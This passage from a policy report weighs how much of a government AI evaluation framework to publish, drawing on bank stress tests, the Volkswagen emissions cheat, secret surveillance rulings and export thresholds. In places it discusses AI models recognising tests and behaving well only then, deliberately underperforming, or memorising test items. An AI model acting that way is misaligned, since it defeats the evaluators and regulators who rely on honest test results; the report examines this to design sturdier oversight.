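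One commenter supported this position by citing a study of an earlier stress test, which the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight had run on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. The study found that full disclosure had made the test ineffective. The government had to take over both companies in 2008. But the agency had written its model into a regulation and did not update it as mortgage lending changed, so the test may have failed more because the model was outdated than because the companies gamed it.

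The Fed had better evidence about publishing results. It concluded that releasing loss estimates for named banks in the first test, in 2009, had increased confidence, although many analysts had warned that this would destabilise the banks. It also refused requests to give banks extra information about the models in private, because its practice was to tell banks nothing about the test that it did not also tell the public. In August 2026, by contrast, the White House showed its AI framework only to invited companies.

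### The lawsuit and the decision to publish

The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, and four other business groups sued the Fed on 24 December 2024. They supported stress testing and did not ask the court to abolish the buffer. They argued that the models and scenarios were binding rules, so the Administrative Procedure Act required the Fed to publish them and take comments. They also accused the Fed of applying secret law, meaning rules a government applies without publishing them.

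In response to the worry about gaming, the groups argued that supervisors could catch a bank that manipulated its results. They also argued that if a bank could improve its score without becoming safer, the model had a flaw that outside experts could help fix. The second argument is persuasive over several years, but in the short run banks could exploit the flaw while the Fed was still taking comments on how to fix it.

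The day before the lawsuit, the Fed had announced that it would open the models to comment. The announcement's title, as given in a later Federal Reserve (2025) statement, included the phrase "evolving legal landscape". According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*, the court paused the case in May 2025 while the Fed wrote new rules. The banks therefore got most of what they wanted before any judge ruled on whether the secrecy was legal.

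In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of every model, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It would take comments on each year's scenario from about mid-October and settle the scenario by mid-February. It would also take comments before using any important model change, defined as one that could move one bank's projected ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

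Aiken and colleagues expected that outside comments would improve the models and that investors would judge banks' risks more accurately. They acknowledged that publication could encourage a model monoculture and could delay changes to the models while risks grew in areas they treated leniently.

### What has happened to capital requirements

The Fed proposed changing several models at the same time as publishing them. Its staff called the effect on capital negligible. They estimated that the changes to the models and the market-shock scenario would have lowered stress capital buffers by an average of 0.23 percentage points in the 2024 and 2025 tests, or about 2.2 per cent of banks' required capital.

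Governor Michael Barr gave a much larger figure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The two estimates are compatible because the staff also counted a new revenue model, which projected lower income and offset much of that increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the revenue model would rely partly on banks' own estimates, which they would have a reason to make more optimistic.

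Both figures describe the effect of changing the test, not of publishing it. Barr complained that the Fed had not tried to estimate how much gaming the test would lower capital.

He also objected that banks would complain about models that overestimated their losses and keep quiet about those that underestimated them, so their comments would push requirements down. He expected disclosure to slow changes to the models and lead banks to invest less in finding their own risks. He warned that the decision was irreversible, because the Fed could not "un-disclose" a model if disclosure did more harm than good.

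The delay that Barr predicted came quickly. In February 2026 the Fed voted to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks. The Fed still ran the 2026 test, but the results did not change how much capital any bank had to hold. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimums in the test and that their combined capital ratio had fallen by 1.6 percentage points.

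The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, banks with large trading businesses will now face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level. That reduction would not be due to publication alone, because averaging would smooth the requirements even if the models had stayed secret.

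Some evidence suggests that the comments were useful. Campbell (2026), *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that Vice Chair Michelle Bowman pointed to two provisions of the final framework that came from public comments. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reported that the Fed was also asking for more advice on modelling one type of bank income. Barr, the only governor to vote against the reforms, still expected them to weaken banks significantly.

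Nobody can yet tell who was right, because the first buffers based on models that the public has commented on are not due until 2027. Even then, researchers will struggle to isolate the effect of publication, because the Fed has proposed changing other capital rules too. In March, Barr (2026) opposed three of those proposals in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, partly because of how they would combine with the stress-test changes.

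### What AI regulators can learn from the banks

The banks' complaint about planning also applies to AI developers, who can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen. But even at its most secretive, the Fed told banks which of them it would test, when, under what law and how a result would become a requirement. Much of this information is not public for the 2026 AI framework. The Fed's history therefore doesn't support hiding a framework's deadlines or the consequences of a bad result.

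The Fed's example is less useful for deciding how much of an AI test to publish. The Fed knows in advance which banks it will test and receives regular data from them, so it can look for suspicious changes between tests. An AI agency has no such list, and under Executive Order 14409 it has a submitted model for at most 30 days.

Gaming an AI evaluation also differs from gaming a bank stress test. A bank that knows the Fed's models must still buy or sell real assets to change its result, whereas a developer that knows the test items can train a model on the answers. The Fed can also spend four months discussing a recession scenario, but an AI threshold might be out of date by then.

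Barr's preferred reform may suit AI better than either side's position in the bank dispute. Orrick's *Fed's Barr calls for preserving 'dynamism' and 'credibility' in bank stress testing* (2025) reports that he suggested separating capital requirements from the stress test so the test could stay flexible. The Bank Policy Institute told Banking Dive that this would "abandon" the move towards transparency. An AI agency could similarly publish its criteria for delaying a model and run separate, less predictable tests to look for new dangers. Developers would need an assurance that a surprising result in those tests could not delay a model under an unpublished standard.

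### Volkswagen and the public emissions test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests cars on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a published schedule that gives the car's speed for every second, while instruments measure the exhaust. The legal limits on emissions are also public.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used information such as the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turned when the car was tested on rollers. When the pattern matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully, and on the road it weakened them. The cars could then pass the test without the drawbacks of running those controls fully in everyday driving.

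Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report gave emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, as multiples of the legal limit:

| Car | Road emissions compared with the US limit |
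|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year, during which it recalled cars for a supposed repair that made little difference. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. The EPA announced on 18 September that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

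Knowing the published schedule helped Volkswagen's engineers cheat, but a secret schedule might not have stopped them, because a car's sensors can detect the difference between any test on rollers and normal driving. The published limit also helped expose the fraud, since the university researchers could compare their measurements with it without asking the EPA or Volkswagen for anything.

The EPA kept its limits public but made its tests less predictable. A week after the announcement, it told manufacturers that it would add new tests, and one official said that manufacturers did not need to know what the tests were.

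Europe had a wider problem. In 2014 the ICCT reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Some of the excess came from manufacturers tuning cars to do well in a mild laboratory test, which was not always illegal. The European Union had been developing a road test since 2011, and from September 2017 new car models had to pass it with portable instruments on board.

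The rules for the European road test are public. A trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes, with roughly equal distances in towns, on rural roads and on motorways, and must stay within set ranges of temperature and altitude. The exact route, traffic and weather vary, so an engineer can't program a car for one known sequence of speeds. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which the EU later reduced to about 1.4 times. Diesel cars approved under these rules have generally emitted far less on the road than earlier ones, although a manufacturer can still design a car that pollutes more outside the test conditions.

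### Why the car case fits AI better than it first appears

Volkswagen wanted a low emissions reading, just as a developer hoping to avoid a delay would want a low reading for dangerous capabilities. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. An AI model could also detect a test and behave well during it, but it might learn to do so without any engineer intending it.

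The remedy for cars was to compare laboratory results with ordinary use. AI regulators could similarly check whether a model behaves the same way in tests as it does for customers. Outsiders could do this for open-weight models, which they can obtain much as the university researchers could obtain a car, but they have far less access to closed models.

An approved car also stays much the same for years, which gave researchers time to find the fraud. Developers release new AI models within months of each other and can change a hosted model's safeguards without giving customers a new product. A portable instrument can measure a car's pollution in grams per kilometre, but nobody has an equally simple unit for the ability to carry out a cyberattack. The public would therefore learn less from a published limit for an AI model unless the agency also described how it reached the score.

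### The secret reading of the telephone-records law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance for national security investigations in the United States. It meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress let the FBI ask the court for business records, and a later version of the law required the records to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation.

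Anyone could read the statute, but few people knew how the court interpreted it. From 2006, the court let the NSA collect records in bulk of a large share of Americans' telephone calls, including the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered, an interpretation under which almost any record would count as relevant.

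On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published an order to the telephone company Verizon. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked the order. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the law's main authors in Congress, objected that lawmakers had never intended it to allow bulk collection. The court had been approving the programme for seven years, but it did not write a full opinion explaining how the records law permitted the programme until August 2013, after the leak.

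Outsiders rejected the government's reading of the law once they could examine it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded by three votes to two that the law did not support the programme. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the government had exceeded the statute.

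The leak may still have done harm. Snowden released many other documents, some describing surveillance techniques, and officials said the disclosures damaged their work. But most of that argument concerns how agencies collected intelligence. Congress and the courts could debate the legal meaning of "relevant" separately, without learning which suspects the NSA was following.

### How the duty to publish opinions has worked

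The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed in June 2015, ended the bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It also required the Director of National Intelligence to review, for public release, every surveillance court opinion that contained a significant interpretation of law. The government must publish as much of each opinion as practicable. If it withholds an entire opinion for national security reasons, it must publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation.

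The government has since published many important opinions, including some that embarrassed it. One from April 2022 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign surveillance database about 278,000 times over several years. Members of Congress cited such findings when they debated renewing the surveillance power in 2024.

Publication has often been slow. The government released an important opinion from April 2017 about two weeks after the court issued it, but took almost a year to release one from October 2018 and 13 months to release the one from April 2022. The original Act set no deadline, but in 2024 Congress required officials to finish each review within 180 days of starting it.

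The executive also decides what to black out, and its redactions can hide the main point. In 2023 the government released two rulings about which companies had to help with surveillance, but concealed the type of business involved. Congress widened the legal definition of such companies in 2024, and critics complained that the public could not tell what problem the new wording was meant to solve. The government also argued that the Act did not cover opinions from before 2015, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to obtain some of them.

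A similar duty would fit the legal side of AI regulation well. The Commerce Department could explain publicly why it thinks export law covers the use of a hosted model, without revealing the jailbreak that worried it in June 2026. Officials could likewise explain how they interpret "covered frontier model".

The duty would be less useful for informal decisions. Judges write opinions that officials can review and redact, but when an official asks a company by telephone to limit a launch, there may be no written reasoning to publish. An AI law would have to require officials to record their reasoning. The approach also works poorly for test items because, unlike legal interpretations, they can lose their value once published.

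### Publishing rules and publishing test content

The table compares what the public could see before each reform. It separates the rule from the detailed method for applying it. The rule determines who is covered and what follows from a result.

| | Bank stress tests before 2025 | US emissions tests before 2015 | Telephone-records programme before June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Public | Public | Secret |
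| Standard | Public formula | Public limits | Public wording, secret interpretation |
| Detailed method | Public scenario, partly secret models | Public to the second | Secret |
| Results | Public for each bank | Public | Little beyond yearly counts of applications |

The cases support publishing the rule. A secret interpretation let the telephone-records programme grow far beyond what many lawmakers thought they had allowed. In the car case, a public limit let outsiders prove that the official test had failed. Public knowledge of who was covered, what the limit was or which law applied caused no obvious harm to any of the three regulators.

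The evidence on test content is mixed. Volkswagen's fraud shows that a predictable test invites cheating and that hiding the schedule may not be enough to prevent it. The Fed has just begun to publish its full models, which may eventually provide better evidence than is available now. In the meantime, Europe's road test offers a compromise in which the rules are public but nobody can predict the exact test.

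Three cases can't establish a general pattern, and these are biased toward openness because secrecy that protects a good test leaves less evidence to study than harmful secrecy that has been exposed. Barr's warning about irreversibility is therefore a reason for an AI agency to start by publishing its rules, which carries little risk, and to be more careful about disclosing the test itself.

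## Which parts can be published without giving the test away?

A government can publish most of an evaluation framework without revealing any test items. For much of the rest, tiered disclosure relies on checks by people who have security clearance but do not work for the testing agency, such as an inspector general, members of a congressional committee or independent assessors.

The overseers are needed because secret material can still contain mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, argues that public transparency alone is not enough because many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Many details of a government's own tests are also confidential for good reason and need an expert to interpret them.

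### The eight parts in turn

A published scope threshold lets a developer find out early whether it faces a review. If the threshold is a score on a secret test and is too sensitive to publish, the agency can use a public screen, like the one De Mooy proposed, to decide which models take that test. In the invented Harbour-60 benchmark, a model that solves 30 of 40 public exercises is then tested on the 60 simulated ports. A model that had memorised the exercises would get a review it did not need, which wastes time but does not let a dangerous model avoid review. A developer could also train its model to fail the exercises, so the agency should be able to ask to test any model that seems stronger than its score.

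If the agency publishes a description of the ability being tested, specialists can check whether the tasks fit it. For Harbour-60, the agency could describe the attack, the kinds of port and the token budget. It would withhold the network layouts and the names of the control programs, because these might help a model recognise the test.

Test items in current use should stay secret, because a model can learn the answers. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and overseers need to see only a sample. They should choose it themselves, or the agency could show them only its best work.

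Publishing the pass or concern criteria is less risky than it sounds, because a developer that knows the cutoff is 15 ports but has never seen the ports can't easily aim for 14. The agency could publish the cutoff and the rule for counting repeated attempts. If the cutoff would reveal how much real ports can withstand, the agency should show it only to overseers.

The government can publish the procedure and deadlines in full. Rivals could use the dates of a particular review to work out when a model will launch, so those dates are sensitive until the developer releases it.

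The agency can immediately publish its rules for choosing early-access partners. It can publish most of the partners' names after the general release, but it should wait longer if a partner still holds a version with weaker safeguards.

Test results are most sensitive before the product is released, when they describe something the company hasn't announced. After the release, the agency can publish a summary and give overseers the full report. Details of an unrepaired software flaw should go only to the people who can fix it.

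The government can publish its legal authority from the start. It can keep its lawyers' advice confidential as long as it names the law it relies on and explains how it interprets that law.

| Part | Public | Cleared overseers only | Withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | A screen that developers can apply themselves | Any score on a secret test | Nothing | Developers need to plan; a secret score may show what worries intelligence agencies |
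| Description of what is measured | The ability, kinds of task, number of tasks and main test conditions | Details that would help a model recognise the test | How an agency learned of a technique | Specialists can spot a badly designed test without its items |
| Test items | Retired items, if harmless | A sample that the overseers choose | All other items in use | Models can learn the answers |
| Pass or concern criteria | Kinds of worrying result, the counting rule and usually the cutoff | A cutoff that would expose a weakness in real systems | Nothing | Outsiders can compare decisions with the standard |
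| Procedure and deadlines | All general rules | Dates of reviews before release | Nothing | Large benefit to developers and almost no risk |
| Who takes part and who gets early access | Rules for choosing partners; most names after release | Names before release | Nothing | Published rules make favouritism harder; early names help rivals and attackers |
| Results | A summary after release | The full report | Unrepaired flaws, except from those fixing them | Users learn what the agency tested |
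| Legal authority | The law and the government's reading of it | Nothing | Private legal advice | The name of a law does not help anyone cheat |

### Public limits in export law

De Mooy cites export rules as precedents for a public limit with a secret assessment, and the clearest of them covers encryption. An encryption program scrambles data with a key made of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, so a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length*, a product that uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data comes under the main encryption control if the key is longer than 56 bits. Any manufacturer can apply that rule before it builds the product.

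Some products above the limit need an individual review. The exporter answers a technical questionnaire, and a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the answers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's published procedure, the exporter may go ahead if 30 days pass without an objection. An update needs a new review if it changes the encryption itself, but not if it is a routine patch.

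Executive Order 14409 also allows 30 days, but nobody outside the process knows what happens after that or whether an updated model needs a second review. The encryption rules cover both points without revealing what the reviewers at Fort Meade look for. However, officials can pause the encryption deadline whenever they need more information or more time to classify a product accurately.

Chip rules use several limits together. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the October 2023 rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, a measure of how many operations it can carry out per second. A data-centre chip needs a regular licence for certain countries if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has high enough performance per square millimetre.

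A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), adds an outside tester. Under it, officials consider sales to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, must first test samples to confirm the chips' performance. Officials still make the final decision, so a company can tell from the public limits whether a sale can get case-by-case review, but not whether it will be approved.

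The closest precedent for AI models is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate this figure in advance with a common approximation, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

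The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, as judged by widely used benchmarks. Exporters could determine for themselves whether a model qualified or ask the government. The effective limit would have risen whenever someone published a better open-weight model, without officials having to amend the rule.

The Commerce Department chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with a main compliance date of 15 May, according to the GAO, which audits the executive for Congress. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that the department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, and that officials had instructions not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury later warned exporters that the rule still had legal effect because the department had not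 formally repealed it. The rule is therefore evidence that officials could write a public threshold for models, but not that the threshold would have worked.

### Why a capability threshold is harder to state

An encryption key's length is part of a product's design and is the same whoever measures it, whereas a model's score depends on how many tokens, attempts and tools the evaluators allow. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict a review before training ends, but they can't know the score until they have trained the model.

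If the benchmark were secret, a developer could not tell from a published cutoff whether its model was close. If the agency also published the benchmark so that developers could interpret the cutoff, models could learn the answers.

Lawmakers keep using computing power because it avoids these problems. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) lists public limits of 10²⁵ operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York. But Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls computing power a proxy for a model's capabilities, and the proxy can fail. De Mooy points out that developers can arrange training to stay under a limit, better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power, and cheap additional training can greatly change what a model can do. The diffusion rule counted later training towards the total, but that does not help when a small amount of training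 adds a dangerous skill.

A workable public capability threshold would probably combine a plain-language description with some public exercises and stated test conditions. For instance, an agency could require a review of any model that can take over a small, weakly defended company network without human help in at least one of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI has already published results for one model in roughly these terms. The developer could run similar exercises itself and ask the agency about a doubtful result.

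Officials could also publish several levels of danger instead of a single threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. It takes the idea from the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and would have the government publish the levels within six months. Developers would then know what each level required of them, but agencies would still have to decide which test results belonged at which level.

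### What two numbers reveal about a secret test

An outsider can judge how reliable a test is from the number of tasks and the threshold, even if every task is secret. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and the government treats a model as covered if it solves half of them. A model that would solve 45 per cent of all tasks of this kind should not be covered, but it might reach the threshold by doing better than usual on the 200 tasks in the benchmark.

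If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The threshold is 5 points, or 1.42 standard deviations, above the model's true rate, so under the normal approximation the model reaches it by luck about 8 per cent of the time. With only 50 tasks, the standard deviation doubles to about 7 points, and the chance of wrongly covering the model rises to about 24 per cent.

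| Number of tasks | Standard deviation | Chance that a 45 per cent model reaches 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 points | About 24 per cent |
| 200 | 3.5 points | About 8 per cent |
| 540 | 2.1 points | About 1 per cent |

The same error can let a dangerous model through, because a model with a true rate of 55 per cent would fall below the threshold just as often.

With 50 tasks, an exact calculation gives about 28 per cent if a score of exactly half counts as covered and 20 per cent if it does not, so the agency should publish its rule for ties. Whether the tasks are independent matters more. If the 200 tasks are 50 groups of four near-copies, and a model solves or fails each group as a whole, the test is only as reliable as one with 50 tasks. An outsider can't see this from the two numbers, but a cleared assessor could check it and publish an estimate of how many independent tasks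 the test is equivalent to.

Publishing the calculation would not reveal anything that could help a model pass. A developer could use it to ask for a retest after a narrow result, and a legislator could use it to ask why an agency delayed a product on the basis of 50 tasks.

### Replacing old items and explaining decisions

Held-out items are tasks that evaluators keep away from developers and the public. They lose value over time because every test exposes them to another model and another group of people. An agency can replace some of them on a schedule, for example by retiring 20 of Harbour-60's ports each year and building 20 new ones. By running a few older models on both the retired and the new ports, it could check whether the new set was harder and adjust the scores.

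Building new simulated ports is the expensive part. Zhang and colleagues commissioned about 1,200 new arithmetic problems for their contamination study, but specialists need far longer to build a realistic port. The new ports also have to differ from the old ones in more than their names, or practice on the old ones would raise a model's score on the new ones.

The agency can then publish the retired items after a delay. Outsiders could examine the test used for last year's decisions, including any wrong answers in it. Their review would come too late to help a developer whose release the agency had wrongly delayed, but it gives evaluators a reason to be careful. The agency would have to hold back items based on a real software flaw until most users had installed the fix, and it might never be able to safely publish an item that revealed an intelligence technique.

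An agency can prove that it did not change a secret threshold after seeing a result. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the document that states the threshold. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the document, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. When the agency later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The document must also include some random text, because otherwise an outsider could try every percentage until one produced the right hash.

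Written reasons are useful straight away. After a Harbour-60 test, the agency could write that the model took control of 22 ports, that the cutoff was 15, and that it was delaying release for 30 days while port operators repaired a particular kind of system. The developer would receive a fuller version. An agency that has to give written reasons will find it harder to delay a model for a reason outside its published criteria.

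### Three proposals and what they would cost

De Mooy's five questions are a checklist for any framework:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

On the second question, De Mooy proposes that the developer may release the model when the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its basis. Each review would end with written reasons for one of five outcomes, ranging from permission to proceed to a formal restriction. A developer could appeal to a different government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and prompt notice of any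 restriction.

De Mooy gives no budget, but publishing these things would cost little. The bigger drawback is that the government would have less freedom to act. If an understaffed agency missed its deadline, a dangerous model could go on sale. Officials could reduce that risk by pausing the deadline, as they can for encryption, but a limit on how often they could do so would keep the deadline meaningful.

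The Atlantic Council article proposes three reforms, to be made first through executive action and then through legislation. Commerce would publish criteria for restricting a model already on the market, including how severe a flaw must be and how much notice the company gets. Congress would then write these criteria into law. CAISI would lead the safety reviews, and BIS could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. Before an emergency shutdown, officials would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The shutdown order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

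The severity criterion would let a company know in advance how an ordinary bug differs from an emergency, which fills the gap that the Fable 5 dispute exposed. The article acknowledges that CAISI would have to grow but doesn't estimate by how much. It also warns that companies may tell CAISI less if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown.

Liu's memo, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), focuses on checking what remains secret. It would have federally funded research centres run the classified tests and report, for each standard, that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined". The NSA director would make the final decision with that report on file.

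The "undetermined" category is useful because test scores are noisy. On a 200-task benchmark, a model whose true rate is exactly 50 per cent will usually score between 43 and 57 per cent. An assessor would want more tasks before placing a model in that range above or below the threshold.

Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so the running cost would be roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. Even the lowest first-year figure is three times CAISI's annual budget. The numbers are rough because the Defense Department does not publish how many staff each centre has. Liu asks for a formal estimate, and a one-year pilot could also test the numbers.

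The centres' independence has limits too. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. The centres Liu names depend on the Defense Department, which also includes the NSA. They have no reason to please AI developers, but they may hesitate to tell their sponsor that its benchmark is poor. Liu accepts that they are not perfectly insulated but considers them a clear improvement on having the NSA check its own standard.

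The plans conflict here. The Atlantic Council article favours CAISI because it works more openly than intelligence agencies, while Liu doubts that CAISI has the staff to finish reviews within 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a possible solution, a new research centre under the Commerce Department that would develop benchmarks and evaluate models. It would be independent of the NSA but take longer to set up than a contract with an existing centre.

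Liu's second recommendation is cheaper and easier to adopt. NIST would consult the public and then publish criteria for trusted partners. This would cost about $2.5 million up front and less than $1 million a year afterwards. An organisation would have to show that it protects critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use. Its commercial advantage would also have to be proportionate to the public benefit. Partners could not be chosen on the basis of a business relationship with the developer.

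CISA has already tried a partnership without published criteria, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021. Most of the first members were large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told it to clarify how organisations could join. Liu's test of commercial advantage would be hard to use consistently, but a small water company could at least read the published criteria and apply.

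### Staying just below the line

Critics of public thresholds can point to the chip export rules of October 2022. After those rules, Nvidia and other designers legally made chips for China that fell below the limits. Nvidia reduced the speed at which its chips exchange data, one of the properties that the rules measured. According to CSET, BIS thought the new chips could be almost as useful for training AI models. BIS dropped that measure in October 2023. By then, Nvidia's H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

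Nvidia could do this because the published measure was a poor guide to what the chips could do. A limit on training operations has the same weakness, since a developer could stop just under the limit, at 9.9 × 10²⁵. A threshold based on a good test of capability is harder to exploit. To stay below it, a developer must either make the model worse at the dangerous task, which is partly what the government wants, or train it to hide its ability. Secret test items and outside assessors protect against such hiding better than a secret cutoff does.

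Random error also discourages developers from aiming just below the threshold. On the 200-task benchmark, a developer who wanted to cut a model's chance of reaching the threshold to around 1 per cent would need a true success rate of about 42 per cent, not 49. The objection still has some force, because a model slightly below any threshold is nearly as dangerous as one slightly above it. Officials could publish a band below the threshold where they may ask for a review if they give written reasons. They would also have to revise the threshold faster than BIS revised its chip limits, since developers now release several new models in seven months.

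### When a summary misleads

A published summary can make a model sound safer than the evidence supports. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that their models have completed the government's review, which customers might take as a general safety certificate. A low score could also come from a small token budget or a model that deliberately underperformed. Yearly statistics can mislead in a similar way, since a year in which officials cleared 19 of 20 models could reflect careful developers or an easy test.

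A standard format would prevent some of this. Each summary could state what the agency tested and did not test, the number of tasks and attempts, the token budget, the margin of error and whether the model's safeguards were on. It could also identify the model version, because a developer may change a hosted model a week later.

Readers still could not tell whether the agency had left out an inconvenient result. Overseers with security clearance could compare the summary with the full report, but they would need permission to tell the public if the summary was misleading, even when they could not explain why.

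## Can courts force the executive to disclose the criteria?

A federal court can order an agency to hand over records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and one lawsuit seeks the 2026 framework this way. So far the government has refused to release any of it. The case will probably depend on the government's claim that the text is classified, because judges rarely overrule officials on classification.

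### How a FOIA case works

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask an agency for records without giving a reason, as long as staff can tell from the request what to look for. The agency normally has 20 working days to say whether it will comply. FOIA covers only existing records, so if officials never wrote down which test results would delay a model, a court cannot use it to make them do so.

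The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office (OSTP) count as agencies under the Act, but a 1996 appeals court ruling held that the National Security Council does not. If the administration moved AI reviews to an office outside the Act, requesters could lose access to new records.

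A requester who shows a "compelling need" can get expedited processing, which puts the request ahead of others. A group whose main activity is informing the public must show that people urgently need to know about something the government is doing. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite the request. If it agrees, it must process the request as soon as practicable, but the Act sets no deadline.

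Staff then search for the records and review them. They may withhold only what one of nine exemptions covers, and they must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, to withhold a record, agencies must usually also foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

If the agency refuses or misses a deadline, the requester can sue. The agency then has to justify each withholding, usually in sworn statements and a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which lists every withheld record with the exemption claimed and the reason. The judge decides independently whether the exemptions apply and may read the records in private. Judges in Washington can order an agency to give records to the requester, who is free to publish them, but a 2017 appeals ruling bars these judges from using FOIA to order the agency itself to publish them.

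### Protect Democracy Project v. ONCD

Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and BIS on 7 August 2026, a week after officials finished the framework. The group requested the framework's text and records of its participants and legal authority, along with similar records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

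*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), by the group's counsel, describes the replies to the request. ONCD wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP would not accept the request as an attachment and asked El-Mallawany to paste the text into an email. BIS and the Treasury had not acknowledged the request by 1 September.

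The group sued that day. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records, with a Vaughn index, by 30 September. In its supporting brief, the group acknowledged that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases. But it cited several cases in which judges set deadlines so that records would arrive in time for a public debate, including one about the census and one about an impeachment.

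OSTP sent 132 pages in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. The pages showed that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, which was expected.

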